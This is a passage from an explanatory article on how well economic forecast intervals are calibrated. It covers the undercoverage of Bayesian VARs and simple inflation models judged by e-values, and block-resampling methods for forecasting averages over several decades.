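| Dynamic factor model | A few common factors extracted from the same series | Sum of the variances of the monthly changes, treating the errors as independent |
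| Random forest | Average of past outcomes that followed similar conditions | Spread of those outcomes |

For most of these models, Grob and colleagues publish tests of the whole distribution, not hit rates. For the "last 20 months" method, however, they report how often inflation fell outside the full range, from the lowest to the highest of the 20 rates. That range should contain 19 outcomes in 21, or 90.5%. Subtracting the reported shares from 100% gives its actual coverage.

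| Months ahead | United States | Switzerland | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 65.9% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 60.7% | 44.3% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| 12 | 49.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The method would work if each month's inflation were an independent draw from a stable distribution. Inflation is closer to a random walk, which sets a new 20-month high or low about 25% of the time. Expected coverage one month ahead is therefore about 75%, close to the American figure. Coverage falls further at longer horizons because inflation has more time to drift out of its recent range. Widening the range slightly on each side would not fix this, because the range describes where inflation has been rather than how far it is likely to move.

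### How the Bayesian VARs failed

For the other models, the evidence is the largest e-value that each record reached, which is the most capital ever held by a bettor who started with one unit and bet against the forecasts. Grob and colleagues treat an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection for forecasts one month ahead. Their rule for overlapping forecasts raises that threshold to about 675 at 12 months.

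| Model | US, 1 month | US, 12 months | Switzerland, 1 month | Switzerland, 12 months | Euro area, 1 month | Euro area, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,870 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1,210 | 12 |
| AR(1) in changes | 18,200 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 205,000 |
| BVAR, Minnesota prior | 2 × 10²² | 7 × 10³¹ | 203 | 3,640 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² |

The BVARs were overconfident in every region, and the choice of prior made little difference. Most of the evidence against them came from the 2008–2009 financial crisis in the United States and from the 2021–2022 inflation surge in the euro area.

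In 12-month-ahead forecasts for the euro area, about 9% of outcomes (roughly 15 of 165) had a PIT of exactly 0 or 1. A normal distribution never gives those values exactly, but software rounds to 1 when an outcome lies more than about eight standard deviations above the forecast. These forecasts therefore missed by at least about eight standard deviations. Even a 99.9% interval would have contained no more than 91% of outcomes.

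Grob and colleagues conclude that the two simple models were surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons. This is true of Switzerland, but the results in the table are more mixed elsewhere. One month ahead, the evidence against both models in the United States passed the threshold during the 1990s. The dynamic factor model had a similar record. Its intervals in that decade were too wide, probably because the data used for estimation included the volatile 1970s. In the euro area, both simple models failed late in the sample, when inflation jumped.

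Intervals based on past errors can also be far too wide, as they were for the rolling mean. Its one-month errors in the United States were typically 3.5 times those of the no-change forecast, and the evidence against it grew in calm years and shrank during crises.

Standard tests missed much of this undercoverage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the distribution of the PITs and a uniform one, and for the American BVARs one month ahead it gave p-values between 0.31 and 0.40. The test is weak at detecting intervals that are too narrow because the miscalibration appears in the tails, where the gap is small. If true errors are 25% larger than the forecaster believes, the largest gap is 0.054, below the 5% critical value of 0.063 for 470 forecasts. A 90% interval would then cover only 81% of outcomes, six standard errors below 90% if the forecasts are independent.

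E-values can also miss faults. The euro-area range of the last 20 months covered 54% of outcomes one month ahead instead of 90.5%, yet its e-value never rose above the starting value of 1. The bettor has to guess the type of fault from earlier forecasts, and loses money when the fault changes. In the early 2000s, for example, the American factor model's intervals went from too wide to too narrow, and the e-value fell while the bettor was still betting that they were too wide. A forecaster who wants to know whether intervals contain the outcome often enough should count hits before using either test.

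### Why the richer models did worse

The BVARs forecast monthly changes in the inflation rate, then add up the changes and their variances to get long-horizon forecasts. Adding the variances is correct only if a surprise in one month has no bearing on the next month's change, and this independence assumption is probably wrong for inflation.

In the United States, using last month's change cut the typical one-month error from 0.398 to 0.362 points, which implies that about 0.4 of each monthly change carries over into the next. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the euro area and 0.1 for Switzerland.

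If inflation rises 0.3 points more than expected and the carry-over is 0.4, it tends to rise another 0.12 points the next month and 0.05 the month after, and the total effect approaches 0.5 points. Adding up separate monthly variances counts only the original 0.3. Over 12 months, that sum gives a standard deviation 3.5 times that of a single monthly shock, while the correct multiple is 5.5. A nominal 90% interval built from the sum would cover about 70% of outcomes.

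If monthly errors were independent, the typical error would grow with the square root of the horizon. The table shows how the published errors actually grew for the BVAR with the Minnesota prior, as multiples of the one-month error.

| Months ahead | Growth if errors are independent | Switzerland | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 2.53 | 2.71 | 4.26 |
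| 12 | 3.46 | 3.76 | 3.97 | 7.22 |

Grob and colleagues found the BVARs clearly not miscalibrated only for Switzerland at three months, which is also the case in which errors grew almost exactly as the models assumed. In the euro area, 12-month errors were twice as large as that assumption implies, so a nominal 90% interval for the year ahead would have covered about 57% of outcomes even if the one-month interval had been exactly right.

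The no-change forecast avoids this problem because it takes its 12-month width from its own 12-month errors. The AR(1) in changes avoids it because its formula carries each surprise forward. The factor model's one-month forecasts were about as accurate as the AR(1)'s, but it adds up variances as the BVARs do, and its e-value at 12 months in the euro area reached 4 × 10²⁵.

The summing rule can't explain failures one month ahead, because those forecasts involve no summing. The BVARs were less accurate at that horizon. With the Minnesota prior, their typical error for the United States was 0.486 points, 34% larger than the AR(1)'s. Each equation multiplies about 20 predictors, including changes in oil prices, by fixed coefficients, and those predictors take extreme values in a crisis. Shock variances were also constant, so the intervals could not widen quickly when errors grew.

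This comparison is therefore weak evidence against Bayesian VARs in general. Clark's BVAR with drifting volatility had coverage close to nominal one quarter ahead, and it forecast longer horizons by simulating whole paths, which automatically carries each surprise forward. The safer conclusion is that a forecaster who adds up a model's one-month variances should first compare the total with the model's actual errors at the longer horizon.

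The random forest seems to be an exception to the poor record of richer models. In the United States, it had the smallest errors of any model at 12 months, 1.34 points against 1.86 for the no-change forecast, and its e-values gave no evidence of miscalibration. But the average in the published formula includes outcomes up to $h$ months after the forecast date, which a forecaster would not yet know. If the code follows the formula, the forest had an unfair advantage that grew with the horizon. The forest also cannot forecast an inflation rate higher than any in its sample. In the euro area, between 6% and 7% of outcomes fell outside the full range of its forecast distribution.

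The length of the record limits all these findings. The 165 year-ahead forecasts for the euro area cover only about 14 non-overlapping periods, and nearly all the evidence against the models comes from one surge in inflation. The BVARs' intervals were far too narrow for that surge, but a single surge is not enough to establish how often such surges should be expected, and therefore how wide the intervals should have been in 2019.

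### Averages over several decades

Pension funds and budget offices need forecasts of average growth or inflation over decades, but postwar quarterly data contain only two separate 32-year periods against which to check them. Chudý and colleagues therefore used daily financial data instead. They fitted each method to 260 daily observations, about as many as there are postwar quarters, and forecast the average over the next 20 to 130 days. A horizon of 130 quarters is a little over 32 years.

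A simple way to build a forecast interval is to average every 130-day stretch in the sample and take the 5% and 95% quantiles of those averages. In simulations with 260 observations, this nominal 90% interval covered 85% of outcomes 20 days ahead and 48% at 130 days, even though the simulated shocks faded quickly.

Two faults combine at the long horizon. The sample holds only two separate stretches of 130 days, too few to estimate well how much 130-day averages vary. The averages of these stretches also lie closer to the sample mean than a future average would, because the stretches make up the sample. If observations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of one stretch differs from the sample mean with variance $\sigma^2(1/130-1/260)$. The future average differs from it with variance $\sigma^2(1/130+1/260)$, which is three times as large.

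Chudý and colleagues adjusted the method by resampling blocks of the series to create many artificial histories, averaging within each, and smoothing the estimated quantiles. In the same simulation, these changes raised coverage at 130 days from 48% to 78%. When shocks faded very slowly, a property called long memory, the adjusted method's coverage was only 58%.

They then tested several methods on US stock returns from 1926 to 2014 and on the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1954 to 2015. The table shows nominal 90% intervals for the average over the next 130 days. Widths are given as multiples of the range that contained the middle 90% of actual averages.

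| Method | Stock returns, coverage | Stock returns, width | Treasury bill rate, coverage | Treasury bill rate, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled blocks, adjusted | 82% | 0.77 | 76% | 0.11 |
| Müller and Watson's robust Bayesian interval | 96% | 1.43 | 72% | 0.12 |
| ARMA-type model, formula | 69% | 0.57 | 36% | 0.09 |
| ARMA-type model, bootstrap | 63% | 0.57 | 46% | 0.16 |

The Treasury bill widths are small because the rate moved so far over six decades that its actual averages span a very wide range. These widths are useful only for comparing methods.

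For stock returns, better coverage did require much wider intervals. Müller and Watson's interval was 86% wider than the one from resampled blocks, and it covered 96% of outcomes at a nominal 90%. At a nominal 67%, it covered 82%. The adjusted blocks fell eight points short.

The bootstrap interval for the Treasury bill rate was the widest of the four but still missed more than half the outcomes. ARMA-type models assume the rate will return towards its sample average, which puts the interval in the wrong place when the rate keeps drifting. The resampled blocks gave better coverage with a narrower interval because the researchers modelled daily changes in the rate. Allowing volatility to drift also improved coverage in the earlier tests of US growth forecasts, while making many intervals narrower.

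These results probably make the ARMA-type models look better than they are. For each horizon, Chudý and colleagues report the better of two versions, with and without changing volatility, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which that would be. At the longest horizon, the evaluation has about 178 separate periods for stock returns and 116 for Treasury bills, so a coverage rate near 90% has a standard error of two to three points. That is precise enough to distinguish 36% from 76%, but not 72% from 76%. A year of daily returns also may not be a good model of 65 years of quarterly output.

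Chudý and colleagues applied the adjusted method to eight economic series from 1947 to 2014. Its 90% interval for average growth in US output per person over the following 50 years runs from −2.9% to 6.5% a year. Output per person would fall by three quarters at the lower limit and grow about 25-fold at the upper limit. The interval for average consumer price inflation runs from −15% to 7.5% a year. Intervals this wide may well contain the outcome, but they would probably be of little use to most people planning a pension fund.

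One of these forecasts can now be checked against the outcome. The interval for average consumer price inflation over the ten years from the end of 2014 ran from −4.8% to 1.6% a year at 67% nominal coverage, and from −9.0% to 4.0% at 90%. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, or roughly 3% a year, which is well above the upper limit of the 67% interval but inside the 90% one.
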